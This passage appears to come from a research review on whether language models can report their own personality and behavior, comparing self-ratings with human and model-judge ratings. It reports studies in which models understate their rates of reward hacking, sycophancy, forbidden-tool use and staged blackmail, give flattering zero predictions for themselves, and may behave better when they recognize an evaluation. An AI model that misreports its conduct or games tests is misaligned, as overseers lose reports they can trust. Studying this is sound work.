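Contreras found the groups in half of the 30 runs and recovered almost the same groups from the other half. The groups didn't match the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism). The models therefore described themselves consistently, in terms that a questionnaire designed for humans would not have captured.

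To measure behavior, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each factor, and sampled every model five times per prompt, for a total of 2,500 responses. In one prompt, a user planned to boil an expensive dry-aged steak for 20 minutes and asked for thoughts, giving the model a chance to defer. Another asked for a realistic thriller scene about getting a fake driver's license, and a third asked how crocodiles differ from alligators.

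The 151 human raters read 300 of the responses and scored each on one statement per factor. For guardedness, the statement was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked." Each model received a median of 37 ratings. Contreras also had three models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judge the full set of responses on the same statements, except that none rated responses from its own company's models.

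### Verbosity and guardedness

The table gives correlations across the 25 models. The noise ceiling in the last column allows for noise in both the self-ratings and the human ratings.

| Factor | Self-ratings and people (95% interval) | People and model judges | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 (−0.21 to 0.46) | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Deference | −0.10 (−0.54 to 0.23) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
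| Guardedness | −0.14 (−0.49 to 0.16) | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| Boldness | 0.10 (−0.33 to 0.47) | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 (−0.18 to 0.70) | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.56 |

Human and model judges agreed fairly well about how the models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18, so the data rule out even moderate accuracy across the five factors as a whole. The results for any single factor are much less clear.

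The self-ratings matched the human ratings most closely on verbosity. The observed correlation was 0.40, and dividing it by the ceiling of 0.56 gives an estimated correlation of 0.71 without the noise in the human ratings. If that estimate is right, models can report their own verbosity fairly accurately, and most of the gap between 0.40 and a perfect correlation comes from that noise.

The estimate is uncertain, though. The interval around 0.40 includes zero, and Contreras calculates that confirming a correlation of that size would take about 50 models. The correction also depends on an estimated reliability of 0.31. Still, two checks support a real relationship. When Contreras analyzed the 20 prompts separately, verbosity was the only factor with a clearly positive average correlation (0.22, with positive correlations on 13 of the 20). The overall correlation also stayed between 0.20 and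 0.47 when any one developer's models were left out.

Even if the relationship is real, it doesn't extend to length. Self-rated verbosity correlated only weakly with the number of words a model wrote (0.12), while people's verbosity ratings correlated more strongly with word count (0.44). The statements in the verbosity factor are mostly about unrequested extras, and self-ratings correlated more strongly with how often a model offered further help (0.35). Counting words is therefore a better way to find a model that gives short answers than asking the models.

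The models' self-ratings of guardedness had a correlation of −0.14 with the human ratings, and correcting for noise only changes this to −0.18. Guardedness should have been the easier test, because people's ratings of it were more reliable than those of any other factor and agreed most closely with the model judges' ratings. Gemini 3.1 Flash rated itself the most guarded of the 25 models, but people rated it the second least guarded. Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations above average.

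Visibility therefore isn't enough for accurate self-reports. People and model judges could agree about which models held back because they had all read the responses, where refusals are easy to see. The models answered the questionnaire without having read any of their own responses, so this visibility didn't help them.

With only 25 models, the contrast between verbosity and guardedness isn't certain either, because their intervals overlap. The models also aren't fully independent, since some come from the same developer and share training methods. The evidence that self-ratings are poor overall is much stronger than the evidence that verbosity is an exception.

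### Is caution more value-laden than verbosity?

Contreras suggests that post-training attaches more value to caution than to elaboration, so models describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave. The human scheme would then still hold, because caution would be both visible and highly evaluative. The self-ratings allow a partial test of this explanation.

A shared habit of claiming to be careful can't explain why the guardedness scores failed to rank the models correctly. If every model had learned this habit, the scores should be high and close together. They are high, averaging about 4 out of 5, but they range from 2.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 4.67 for Gemini 3.1 Flash, which is more than enough spread to rank the models correctly.

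Contreras's suggestion could still be right if post-training pushes some models further than others. Developers don't agree that more caution is always better, because an assistant that refuses harmless requests is less useful. All three Claude models rated themselves less guarded than average, and both Gemini models rated themselves more guarded. These differences could reflect what each company taught its models to say about caution, but the data don't show that. A proper test would compare how desirable each disposition is for an assistant with how inaccurate the self-ratings are, and it would need many more than five factors.

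A simpler explanation is that the questionnaire and the raters measured different things. Only six of the 16 guardedness statements are about declining or distrusting requests. Others are about drawing on standard sources, keeping oneself out of the response or being functional rather than personable. An impersonal model can still answer everything, and a rater who asks whether it "held back" would then give it a low guardedness score.

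The prompts may have contributed too. Most of them, such as the one about crocodiles, give a model little reason for caution. On the four prompts written for guardedness, the correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was 0.35, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.62. This hints that self-ratings may partly reflect how cautious models are where caution matters, but it is based on only six to nine ratings per model. On the four prompts written for responsiveness, the correlation was −0.42. Neither result is statistically significant after correcting for testing five factors. An earlier version of the paper also reported a positive correlation for guardedness, which disappeared when Contreras fixed a scoring error.

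Kocielnik and colleagues recommend asking about a specific behavior instead of a broad trait when the behavior is known in advance, because broad traits are poor predictors of people's choices in particular tasks too. But a close match between question and test doesn't guarantee accuracy. Taubenfeld and colleagues built their scenarios directly from questionnaire statements, and the self-ratings still often ranked the models wrongly.

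Deference fits the idea of a shared, value-laden self-description better than caution does. All 25 models scored between 1.01 and 1.98 out of 5 on deference, and Contreras interprets this as every model rejecting a deferential description of itself. The scoring makes this less clear, because each of the 26 statements counts toward deference only when the model disagrees with it, and many are flattering, such as "I acknowledge errors directly and move on to the corrected information." A score near 1 means the model strongly agreed with almost all the statements.

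The models may have been claiming good qualities, or they may tend to agree with any questionnaire statement. Such a tendency could also explain the high average for guardedness, where agreement always raises the score. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest deference score, at about 2, but this means only that it agreed less emphatically than the others. People rated it more than a standard deviation below average for deference.

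The human ratings can't establish how accurate the deference scores are, because their reliability was only 0.31 and their correlation with the model judges was 0.25, with an interval that includes zero. The judges also agreed less with one another about deference than about any other factor. Until observers can agree on which models defer, the correlation of −0.10 between self-ratings and human ratings is weak evidence of whether the models know how deferential they are.

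### Desirable answers on questionnaires

Social desirability bias is the tendency to claim desirable traits and deny undesirable ones. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to the psychologist Edwards, who in the 1950s related a trait's desirability to how likely people are to say they have it. A model with this bias would report strongly valued traits least accurately, as the human scheme predicts.

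Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, detected the bias without measuring behavior. They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and varied the number of questions in each prompt, which shouldn't affect a stable self-description. As the number rose from 1 to 20, GPT-4's scores on the four desirable traits increased, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

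The likely cause is that several questions together reveal the purpose of the test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify a personality survey from five questions more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, its answers shifted even on a single question. They also reworded all the items so that agreeing meant having less of the trait. The shift shrank by about half but kept its direction, which it would not have done if GPT-4 had merely been agreeing more.

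When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, Llama 2's scores shifted by 0.18 standard deviations and GPT-4's by 1.06. Two models with the same underlying scores could therefore look quite different on a long questionnaire. Contreras avoided this build-up by asking one question per conversation, but still asked the model to rate its "typical behavior", which makes clear that the task is a self-assessment.

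Newer models can also shift their answers, at least when asked to. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model filled in the questionnaire once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. On an ordinary rating scale, the instruction to impress moved the answers in the desirable direction for all nine models on all five traits.

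Okada and colleagues then paired almost equally desirable statements about different traits and asked which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 combinations still shifted clearly. However, the answers recovered the invented personalities somewhat less well, perhaps partly because 30 comparisons give less information than 60 ratings. The experiment shows that models can identify which answers look good and that pairing statements this way makes that ability harder to exploit. It didn't measure how much models distort answers about themselves when nobody has asked them to make an impression.

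When Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict their rates of harmful behavior, the models understated them by 19 percentage points on average, as social desirability would predict. *Your LLM, Your Style* compared questionnaire scores with choices between two equally sensible options and found an average gap of 22.7 points. The gap was largest, at 47.5 points, for acting rashly when upset, where models often erred in the opposite direction, describing themselves as more impulsive than they were. The exact size of the gap means little because questionnaire scores and choice rates don't share a natural unit. But neither a desire to look good nor training to sound good would alone explain why models exaggerated their rashness.

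### Why agreement with model judges is weak evidence

Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers often have other models judge behavior. This is risky when checking self-reports because the judges went through similar training and may share the same biases. *PACIFIC* (2026) tested whether a model could infer users' personalities from their stated preferences. The model recognized every high score on a trait but only 0–40% of the low ones, such as those reflecting a preference for routine over new experiences. The paper attributes this to a desirability bias from post-training. If so, the bias affects how models describe others as well as themselves.

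In Contreras's data, self-ratings of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A researcher who relied on the judges would have concluded that models rate their own responsiveness fairly accurately. People and judges agreed (0.59), so checking the judges against people would not have revealed the discrepancy.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is suspicious. Suppose that actual behavior is the only thing the three sets of scores have in common, and let a, b and c be the correlations of the self-ratings, the judges and the people with that behavior, none of them negative. The self-ratings and the judges then correlate at ab, the judges and the people at bc, and the self-ratings and the people at ac. Since b can't exceed 1,

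ac ≥ ab × bc = 0.53 × 0.59 ≈ 0.31.

The observed value was 0.18. One explanation is that self-ratings and judges' ratings share an influence other than behavior. Models may have learned a common idea of how a good assistant sounds, which shapes both how they describe themselves and how they judge others. Answer length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the link between the two kinds of rating, because it remained at 0.67 after Contreras controlled for all three.

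The evidence for a shared bias is only suggestive. With 25 models, the shortfall from 0.31 to 0.18 could be due to chance. A direct comparison of 0.53 with 0.18 gave a p-value of 0.042, which would not be significant after correcting for testing five factors. The judges also rated 100 responses per model and people only about 12, so the judges' averages have less sampling noise and should correlate more highly with any accurate report. But correcting for the noise in the human ratings only raises 0.18 to 0.26, which closes little of the gap.

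Using several judges and checking that they agree doesn't solve the problem, because a shared bias makes them agree more. The judges' verbosity ratings had a correlation of 0.87 with word count, twice that of people's ratings, so they came close to measuring only length. Contreras recommends testing judges of abstract traits against human ratings instead of other models' output.

Counting words or phrases avoids the need for raters, but the counts still have to be checked against the trait they are meant to measure. Contreras counted phrases such as "I can't" and "seek professional" as signs of refusal. People tended to rate models that used these phrases more often as less guarded (a correlation of −0.42), perhaps because the phrases often appeared as polite asides in answers that engaged with the question. Contreras therefore drew no conclusion from the count, and the study has no measure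 of caution that doesn't depend on someone's judgment.

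## Whether a model's report is about that model

A model can predict its own behavior fairly well without knowing anything specific to itself. Most assistants learn from similar text and go through similar training, so a description that fits assistants in general partly fits each of them. Self-specific knowledge is knowledge of how one model differs from the others. To detect it, researchers have to compare a model's self-report with predictions made without it. Blandfort and Pawar point out that earlier studies of stated and actual behavior lacked this comparison.

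### How a generic report can look accurate

Suppose models differ in how often they abandon correct answers when a user objects, but most do so least in mathematics and most in ethics. Models X and Y each depart from this pattern in a different way. When asked about themselves, both give the figures in the last column, which are half the other models' averages.

| Subject | Average of other models | Model X | Model Y | Report from X and from Y |
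|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0% | 5% |
| Chemistry | 20% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| History | 30% | 30% | 30% | 15% |
| Law | 40% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Ethics | 50% | 60% | 40% | 25% |

The report's figures have a correlation of 0.85 with X's measured rates, and the same correlation with Y's. A researcher who tested only X might conclude that it knows itself well, without seeing that the figures fit Y equally well. The figures also don't show that X gives way more than Y in ethics, or that Y, unlike X, gives way most in law.

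### Fifteen ways to predict a model's behavior

Blandfort and Pawar tested six small or mid-sized models and three that they class as frontier models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model twice, once without reasoning (text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers) and once with a little reasoning, for a total of twelve entries. For each entry, they measured behavior on nine evaluations and compared it with the predictions of fifteen methods.

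The researchers used part of each evaluation to choose the wording and settings of the methods, except for one evaluation, on blackmail and similar acts, which they used only for the final test. They then wrote down their predictions and scored the remaining conditions once. Of the thirteen predictions, nine held, one partly held and three failed.

The table gives each method's correlation with measured behavior across conditions, averaged over models and evaluations.

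| Information available | Prediction | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model predicts its own rate | 0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model predicts the rate for capable AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| Description of the situation | The model predicts how often it would put one value above another | 0.09 |
| Description of two situations | The model picks the one where it is more likely to act that way | 0.22 |
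| Measured rates in other conditions | The model predicts its own rate | 0.19 |
| Measured rates in other conditions | An outside analyst (Claude Sonnet 4) predicts the model's rate | 0.28 |
| The same rates as one block of text | The outside analyst predicts the model's rate | 0.30 |
| Exact test items | The model predicts its own rate | 0.24 |
| Exact test items | The model predicts the rate for capable AI agents in general | 0.28 |
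| Exact test items | Other models predict their own rates, averaged | 0.35 |
| Two exact test items | The model picks the one where it is more likely to act that way | 0.22 |
| New scenarios written from the description | Behavior measured in those scenarios | 0.14 |
| New scenarios written from the test items | Behavior measured in those scenarios | 0.11 |
| Other models' self-reports | Average of the reports | 0.10 |
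| Other models' measured behavior | Average of the rates | 0.53 |

The best predictor of a model's behavior was the average behavior of the other models, excluding the same model at a different reasoning setting. This average shows how much of the pattern models have in common. Self-reports don't have to beat it, because a developer must measure several models to calculate it.

### Taking the model out of the question

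When models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions of how often they would behave a certain way were almost unrelated to what they did. One reason is that on PropensityBench, which tests whether a model under growing pressure uses a tool it has been told to avoid, every model predicted 0% use of the tool in every condition.

Blandfort and Pawar checked whether the models had better information than these answers revealed. The answers were stable, with a reliability of 0.8 to 0.95, so random variation doesn't explain the result. They also borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive topics, in which the respondent states only how many items on a list apply. Comparing the counts for lists with and without a given behavior gives a rate for that behavior without the respondent having to admit to it. Across four evaluations and the six smaller models, these rates had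 a correlation of 0.00 with behavior.

Rewriting the question in slang and adding that models do this all the time raised Llama 4 Maverick's correlation on PropensityBench to about 0.47. The other models responded to the same wording with denials or noise. Blandfort and Pawar concede that such tests can't fully distinguish a model that lacks the information from one that misreports it.

The model was then shown the exact test items and predicted its response to each one separately. The average of up to 20 predictions was its predicted rate for the condition. The correlation rose to 0.24, about a quarter of what the noise ceilings allow, but asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Across matched pairs, the difference (self minus general) was −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.03, so asking about the model itself improved the correlation at most slightly.

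The generic version's lead on questions based on descriptions (0.16 against 0.04) is less certain, because the descriptions addressed the model as "you" even when the final question was about agents in general. When Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person, the two versions scored 0.07 and 0.06 on the data they had used for tuning. With the exact items, the third-person versions scored 0.37 and 0.38. The generic question is therefore as accurate as the personal one, but there is little reason to think it is more accurate.

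Equal scores don't show whether the answers contain information specific to the model, because a model asked about agents in general might work out what it would do itself. Blandfort and Pawar found some evidence of this when they showed models exam questions and asked them to predict how well a particular named model would do. The predictions correlated more with the predicting model's own results (0.28) than with the named model's (0.21), perhaps because models rate questions that are hard for them as hard for everyone.

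A better test is whether a model's answers fit its own behavior more closely than they fit other models' behavior. X's report in the toy example would fail this test. In the real data, answers based on the exact items correlated 0.27 with the answering model's behavior and 0.25 with other models' behavior, an advantage of 0.02. In the tuning data, the advantage was largest on PropensityBench (0.21) and exam performance (0.17). In the final test, those two advantages fell to −0.11 and 0.03, so the apparent self-knowledge in the tuning data was probably due to chance.

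The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). This comparison favors the average, because averaging many forecasts removes errors that a single forecast keeps. But single models sometimes also predicted a model better than it predicted itself. When asked about models by name from descriptions alone, all five other small models were better than Llama 3.3 70B at predicting which exam subjects Llama would do well in (correlations of 0.29 to 0.50, against 0.07 for Llama).

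Zeng and colleagues found something similar when they had one model explain another's responses to individual prompts. A stronger Qwen model explained a Llama model's behavior better than Llama did. A different pair of models showed an advantage for self-explanation on one task, but general ability seemed to matter at least as much as whether a model was explaining itself.

A model's track record didn't help that model more than it helped others. The outside analyst, using the same measured rates, scored 0.28, while the model scored 0.19. The analyst may just be a better forecaster, so Blandfort and Pawar also had each of the six smaller models read every model's record and predict the rest of that model's behavior. Models scored 0.24 on their own records and 0.25 on other models' records. A model that can look up its past behavior may therefore describe itself more accurately, but another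 model with the same record would do about as well.

### How much there was to know

If all models behaved identically, self-specific knowledge would be impossible, and failing to find it would mean nothing. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimate how much of a model's behavior is its own. Let r_pool be the correlation between the model's measured rates and the average rates of the other models, and let c be the noise ceiling. Then

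self-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)².

The squared term is the share of reliable variation between conditions that the other models' behavior accounts for. In the toy example, r_pool for model X is 0.845. If X's rates are exact, c is 1 and the share left unexplained is 1 − 0.71 = 0.29. If noise lowers c to 0.95, the unexplained share falls to 1 − 0.79 = 0.21, because some of the variation that seemed specific to X is measurement error.

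The next table shows correlations for each evaluation. "Self" and "generic" are the two questions asked with the exact items.

| Evaluation | Behavior | Self | Generic | Other models' behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| Reward hacking | Picking a wrong answer that earns more points | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when the user objects | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
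| MASK | Asserting something it doesn't believe, under pressure | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under pressure | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| τ² transfer | Handing an airline customer to a human agent | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| DiscrimEval | Favoring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| τ² policy | Breaking the airline's rules for a customer | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
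| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking or letting someone die, in staged scenarios | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The self-specific share is about 0.04 for exam performance and 0.10 for reward hacking, where models mostly go wrong in the same subjects. Even complete knowledge of its own peculiarities would hardly improve a model's predictions there. The share is 0.62 on PropensityBench, 0.69 for transfers to a human, 0.76 on DiscrimEval and about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules. A model's failure to report its individual behavior is much more informative in these cases, because there is much more such behavior to report.

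The airline figures need caution, though, because the final test had only seven conditions per model, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The models also saw only the opening of each conversation, so a poor prediction may mean only that long conversations are hard to forecast. DiscrimEval is a cleaner test because each case is a single question that the model saw in full, and the score uses up to 33 comparisons per model. The personal and generic questions scored the same on that test.

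The share is an upper limit on what a model could report, since the model may be unable to describe some of its stable quirks. The share also depends on which other models are in the comparison. Blandfort and Pawar use it to rank the evaluations and don't treat the exact values as measurements of the self-knowledge available to a model.

The study also tested whether self-predictions add information beyond the average behavior of other models. Predictions from descriptions added nothing detectable. Predictions from the exact items added a little, with a partial correlation of 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20), mostly from sycophancy and DiscrimEval. This is the study's best evidence for self-specific knowledge, but it is weak because a model that reads the items well can also pick up general patterns that the average of this particular group of models misses.

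A more direct check used the difference between a model's answer about itself and its answer about agents in general. If the word "you" led the model to use self-knowledge, that difference should be largest where the model's behavior most exceeds the other models' average. In four versions of the test, the correlation between the difference in answers and the excess in behavior was between −0.03 and 0.05, and every interval included zero.

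### The flattering shift

Asking models about themselves consistently made their predictions more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from descriptions predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general (interval 11 to 19). With the exact items, the gap was 9 points. Models working from descriptions also predicted exam scores 7 points higher for themselves, so the shift isn't a general preference for low numbers. There was almost no shift on DiscrimEval, where the measured difference is neither good nor bad in itself.

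This resembles the social desirability bias that models show on questionnaires, but the answers suggest a more specific cause. When asked "would you", a model often stated a rule, such as that it would not do this, and answered exactly 0. When asked about a typical assistant, the same model estimated a frequency and sometimes mentioned that assistants give weight to a user's confidence. In one comparison using the exact items, the model's answer about itself was 0 and its answer about a typical assistant was higher in 27% of cases, while the reverse happened in 3%.

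Spelling out the misconduct strengthened this effect. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction for reward hacking fell from 75% to 0% when the question defined the behavior as picking a wrong answer for points.

Even the size of the understatement was largely the same across models. On PropensityBench, a model's own self-report was too low by 32 points, and so was the average of the other models' self-reports. A developer learns little about a model from its reassuring answer if the others would give the same one.

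The generic question reduces the bias but can overshoot. For reward hacking, predictions from descriptions were on average 2 points too low when models answered about themselves and 31 points too high when they answered about agents in general. The two versions also ranked conditions differently, so asking generically does more than remove a self-flattering bias. Blandfort and Pawar added the analysis of this shift after seeing the test results, but they had already predicted that self-reports would understate behavior overall, and the results confirmed this.

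### Frontier and smaller models

Blandfort and Pawar found no clear difference in self-report accuracy between frontier and smaller models on the four evaluations that needed only short text exchanges: DiscrimEval, exam performance, sycophancy and reward hacking. Frontier models' self-reports from descriptions were 0.02 more accurate, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17. With the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller models 0.32.

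The interval is too wide to show that the groups are equal. Across all twelve entries, those with higher exam scores tended to give more accurate self-reports (a correlation of 0.48, p ≈ 0.12), and a larger sample might confirm this trend. Even then, the gain would have to be specific to a model's own behavior to show that its reports are about itself. Frontier models' predictions from the exact items fit the smaller models' behavior about as well as their own. Reasoning improved those predictions by 0.06 for GPT-5.5 and 0.19 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but it improved their predictions about agents in general by 0.26 and 0.28.

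The scoring also leaves out cases where a flattering answer was true. GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the final PropensityBench test, so its prediction of 0% was correct. Blandfort and Pawar excluded it because, with no variation between conditions, there was nothing to correlate. A denial can therefore be true, but it carries little information because models that did use the forbidden tools also predicted 0%. Blandfort and Pawar also can't rule out that some frontier models recognized the evaluations and behaved better than they would in actual use.

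### Studies in which stated preferences predict behavior

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found much stronger links between what models state and what they do. They tested five unnamed frontier models on 72 entities that a user might donate to. They asked each model which of two entities had "the most positive impact on the world", for all 2,556 pairs, and turned the answers into a ranking. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 in the lottery asked which of two entities to donate to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98.

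The rankings also predicted refusals. Models often declined to choose for the user, and they did so more often when the entities ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). This is more surprising than the result for donation advice. Asking which entity does the most good is nearly the same as asking which one deserves a donation, so consistent answers are expected, but the first question isn't about refusing.

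The link was weaker when the behavior was less closely related to the question. Slama and colleagues gave models a reading test and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Two of the five models scored higher for entities they preferred, but the gap between the most and least preferred was under one percentage point. One model showed the opposite pattern and two showed none. Slama and colleagues detected no effect on longer tasks with tools, although the experiment could have missed a small one.

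Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked more closely at whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. Seven models chose between outcomes such as saving lives in different countries, and a ranking fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake picked the work done for the model's preferred outcome as better 51.2% of the time, which is no different from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work and the judges could recognize it.

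These studies cover what a model favors, not how it behaves. Their positive results could still reflect knowledge a model has specifically about itself, but Slama and colleagues didn't test whether a model's ranking predicts its own advice better than another model's ranking would. Their control showed only that the rankings weren't alphabetical. If all five models agree about which entities do the most good, any of their rankings would predict any model's advice.

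*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about Zhou and Ackerman's experiments, gives some reason to expect such agreement, describing the preferences as "generally pretty similar across models". Those preferences were about lives and policies, though, and models may differ more about where to donate. All five models ranked the same 72 entities, so one could use the existing data to compare how well each model's advice matches its own ranking with how well it matches the average of the other four models' rankings.

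The donation correlations would probably remain high, but they would be much weaker evidence that a model's report is about that model in particular. Refusals on the reading test already suggest that individual models behave in ways the rankings failed to predict. One model refused more often when the money would go to entities it ranked low (0.69), while another did so for entities it ranked high (−0.54).

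Another objection is that the form of the question hides what a model could report. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that a single number may lose information about when a model would act in a certain way. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) showed how much the form can matter. They asked 24 models which value should take priority in every pair drawn from 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness. They then ranked the same values by the models' choices in 3,000 detailed dilemmas.

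When models had to pick a side in both parts, the match between the two rankings varied widely. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2, but it rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions also allowed "equal" and "it depends". If a model treats two values as equal, a forced choice still counts as a win for one of them, which adds errors to the ranking. With the extra options, models gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions, and the ranking used only the rest.

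When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation was close to zero or negative for many models. They avoided choosing so often that their remaining choices gave a poor ranking. The same models can therefore appear consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers the researcher permits. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own ranking into its instructions and told it to follow that order, its choices in the dilemmas often matched the ranking less well than before.

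Better questions could therefore raise the low correlations that Blandfort and Pawar found. But when they tried forced choices between situations, with "equal" as an option in some versions, the answers still fit other models' behavior about as well as the answering model's own. Mahajan and colleagues don't compare a model's answers with other models' behavior. Their 16 values come from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI published for their models, and models trained toward similar principles may rank them similarly, so a correlation of 0.7 could come from a ranking that most assistants would give.

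Comparing how strongly several models show a trait makes self-specific knowledge easier to recognize, because a purely generic answer gives every model the same score. If the link Contreras found between self-rated and observed verbosity is real, it would therefore reflect knowledge of how those models differ.

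## Predicting one answer and knowing a tendency

Some experiments suggest that models do have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You know whether you are hungry without observing your own behavior, but other people have to infer it from what you do or say. If a model has similar access to whatever produces its behavior, it might be able to report its dispositions, even though Blandfort and Pawar found almost no sign of this across nine evaluations.

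The argument is that if a model predicts its own behavior better than another model with the same evidence does, it must be using inside information, and that a model with such information should be able to describe its tendencies. Researchers disagree about how often models have this predictive advantage and whether it comes from inside information. The step from predicting behavior to describing tendencies is the weakest part of the argument.

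### Training a model on its own answers

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) devised the test that most later work uses. They recorded a model's answers to many prompts, then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a limited set of examples) to answer questions about what it would do. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, give the example of a model that reads a prompt and must state the second character of the output it would produce. Other questions asked whether the model would choose a wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without first writing out its response to the prompt.

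Binder and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same training on Llama 3 70B's answers that Llama had received, so both models had the same evidence. They then asked both models about Llama's answers to kinds of prompt that the training hadn't covered. Llama was right just under half the time and GPT-4o just under a third, although GPT-4o was the more capable model in general.

To check whether Llama had memorized facts about itself during this training, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model again to change how it answered, without training it further to predict itself. Its predictions moved toward the new behavior, whereas a model relying on memorized facts would have kept predicting the old behavior.

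The advantage held only for simple properties of short answers. Binder and colleagues couldn't produce it on more complex tasks or on tasks very different from the training. They also found no privileged access in tests that planted hints in the prompt, according to *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which notes that a later study did. The 2026 paper also describes training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer. Each of these small models learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself.

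Results on some other tasks support privileged access. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to describe what features of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity represent. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71–89% of its eventual performance, depending on the measure, compared with 24–66% for Qwen3-8B. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers help predict its behavior more than other models' explanations do, even when the other models are stronger. Zeng and colleagues had found the opposite for a Llama model. None of these studies asked models how often they behave a certain way across many situations.

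### Self-simulation

The simplest explanation for Binder and colleagues' result is self-simulation, in which a model internally computes the answer it would give and then reports the property it was asked about. Suppose a model would answer "elephant" if asked to name a large animal. When asked for the second letter of that answer, it can compute "elephant" internally and reply "l" without any stored knowledge about how it usually answers.

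A language model produces text one piece at a time, computing each piece in a forward pass, a single run of the text so far through the network's layers. Self-simulation works when the hypothetical answer appears among the intermediate results of a forward pass. If the model's behavior changes, its predictions then change too, because the same connections produce both. Long responses are harder to predict this way. Whether a story ends happily can depend on hundreds of words, each chosen in its own pass, so the model usually can't work out the ending in any one pass.

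Blandfort and Pawar found that models trying to predict another model's exam results partly described their own. Self-simulation may also explain this, because a model that works through a question is influenced by its own answer, even when it is predicting another model's.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested whether ten models could predict their own behavior without being trained to do so. In one task, a model had to name one of the first ten words of its response before writing it. The models were right 38–60% of the time. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

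Naphade and colleagues also gave GPT-5.2 ethical dilemmas and asked it to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning. These predictions were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers conclude that the model has hidden access to its later decisions, but asking for a prediction may instead have made it treat the dilemma more carefully. Their analysis of a smaller Qwen model fits this explanation. Asking that model for a prediction made its attention spread more widely over the text, which the researchers associate with more careful analysis.

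### The similarity objection

A model may predict itself better than other models do because no other model is as similar to it. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data and have different habits, so GPT-4o had to learn an unfamiliar pattern to predict Llama, while Llama started close to the right answers. Song, Mahowald and Hu criticize Binder and colleagues for controlling only for the fine-tuning data and not for this similarity.

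Their own experiment used 21 open models, some of them near twins that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. Song and colleagues measured each model's preference between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence in two ways. They compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the two sentences, and they also asked the model to judge the sentences. They then correlated the judgments of every model A with the probabilities of every model B. The test amounts to fitting this equation:

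agreement(A, B) = a + b × similarity(A, B) + c × same(A, B).

Similarity is the correlation between the two models' probability-based preferences, and "same" is 1 when A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. Privileged access would make c positive, because a model's judgments would match its own probabilities better than similarity alone predicts.

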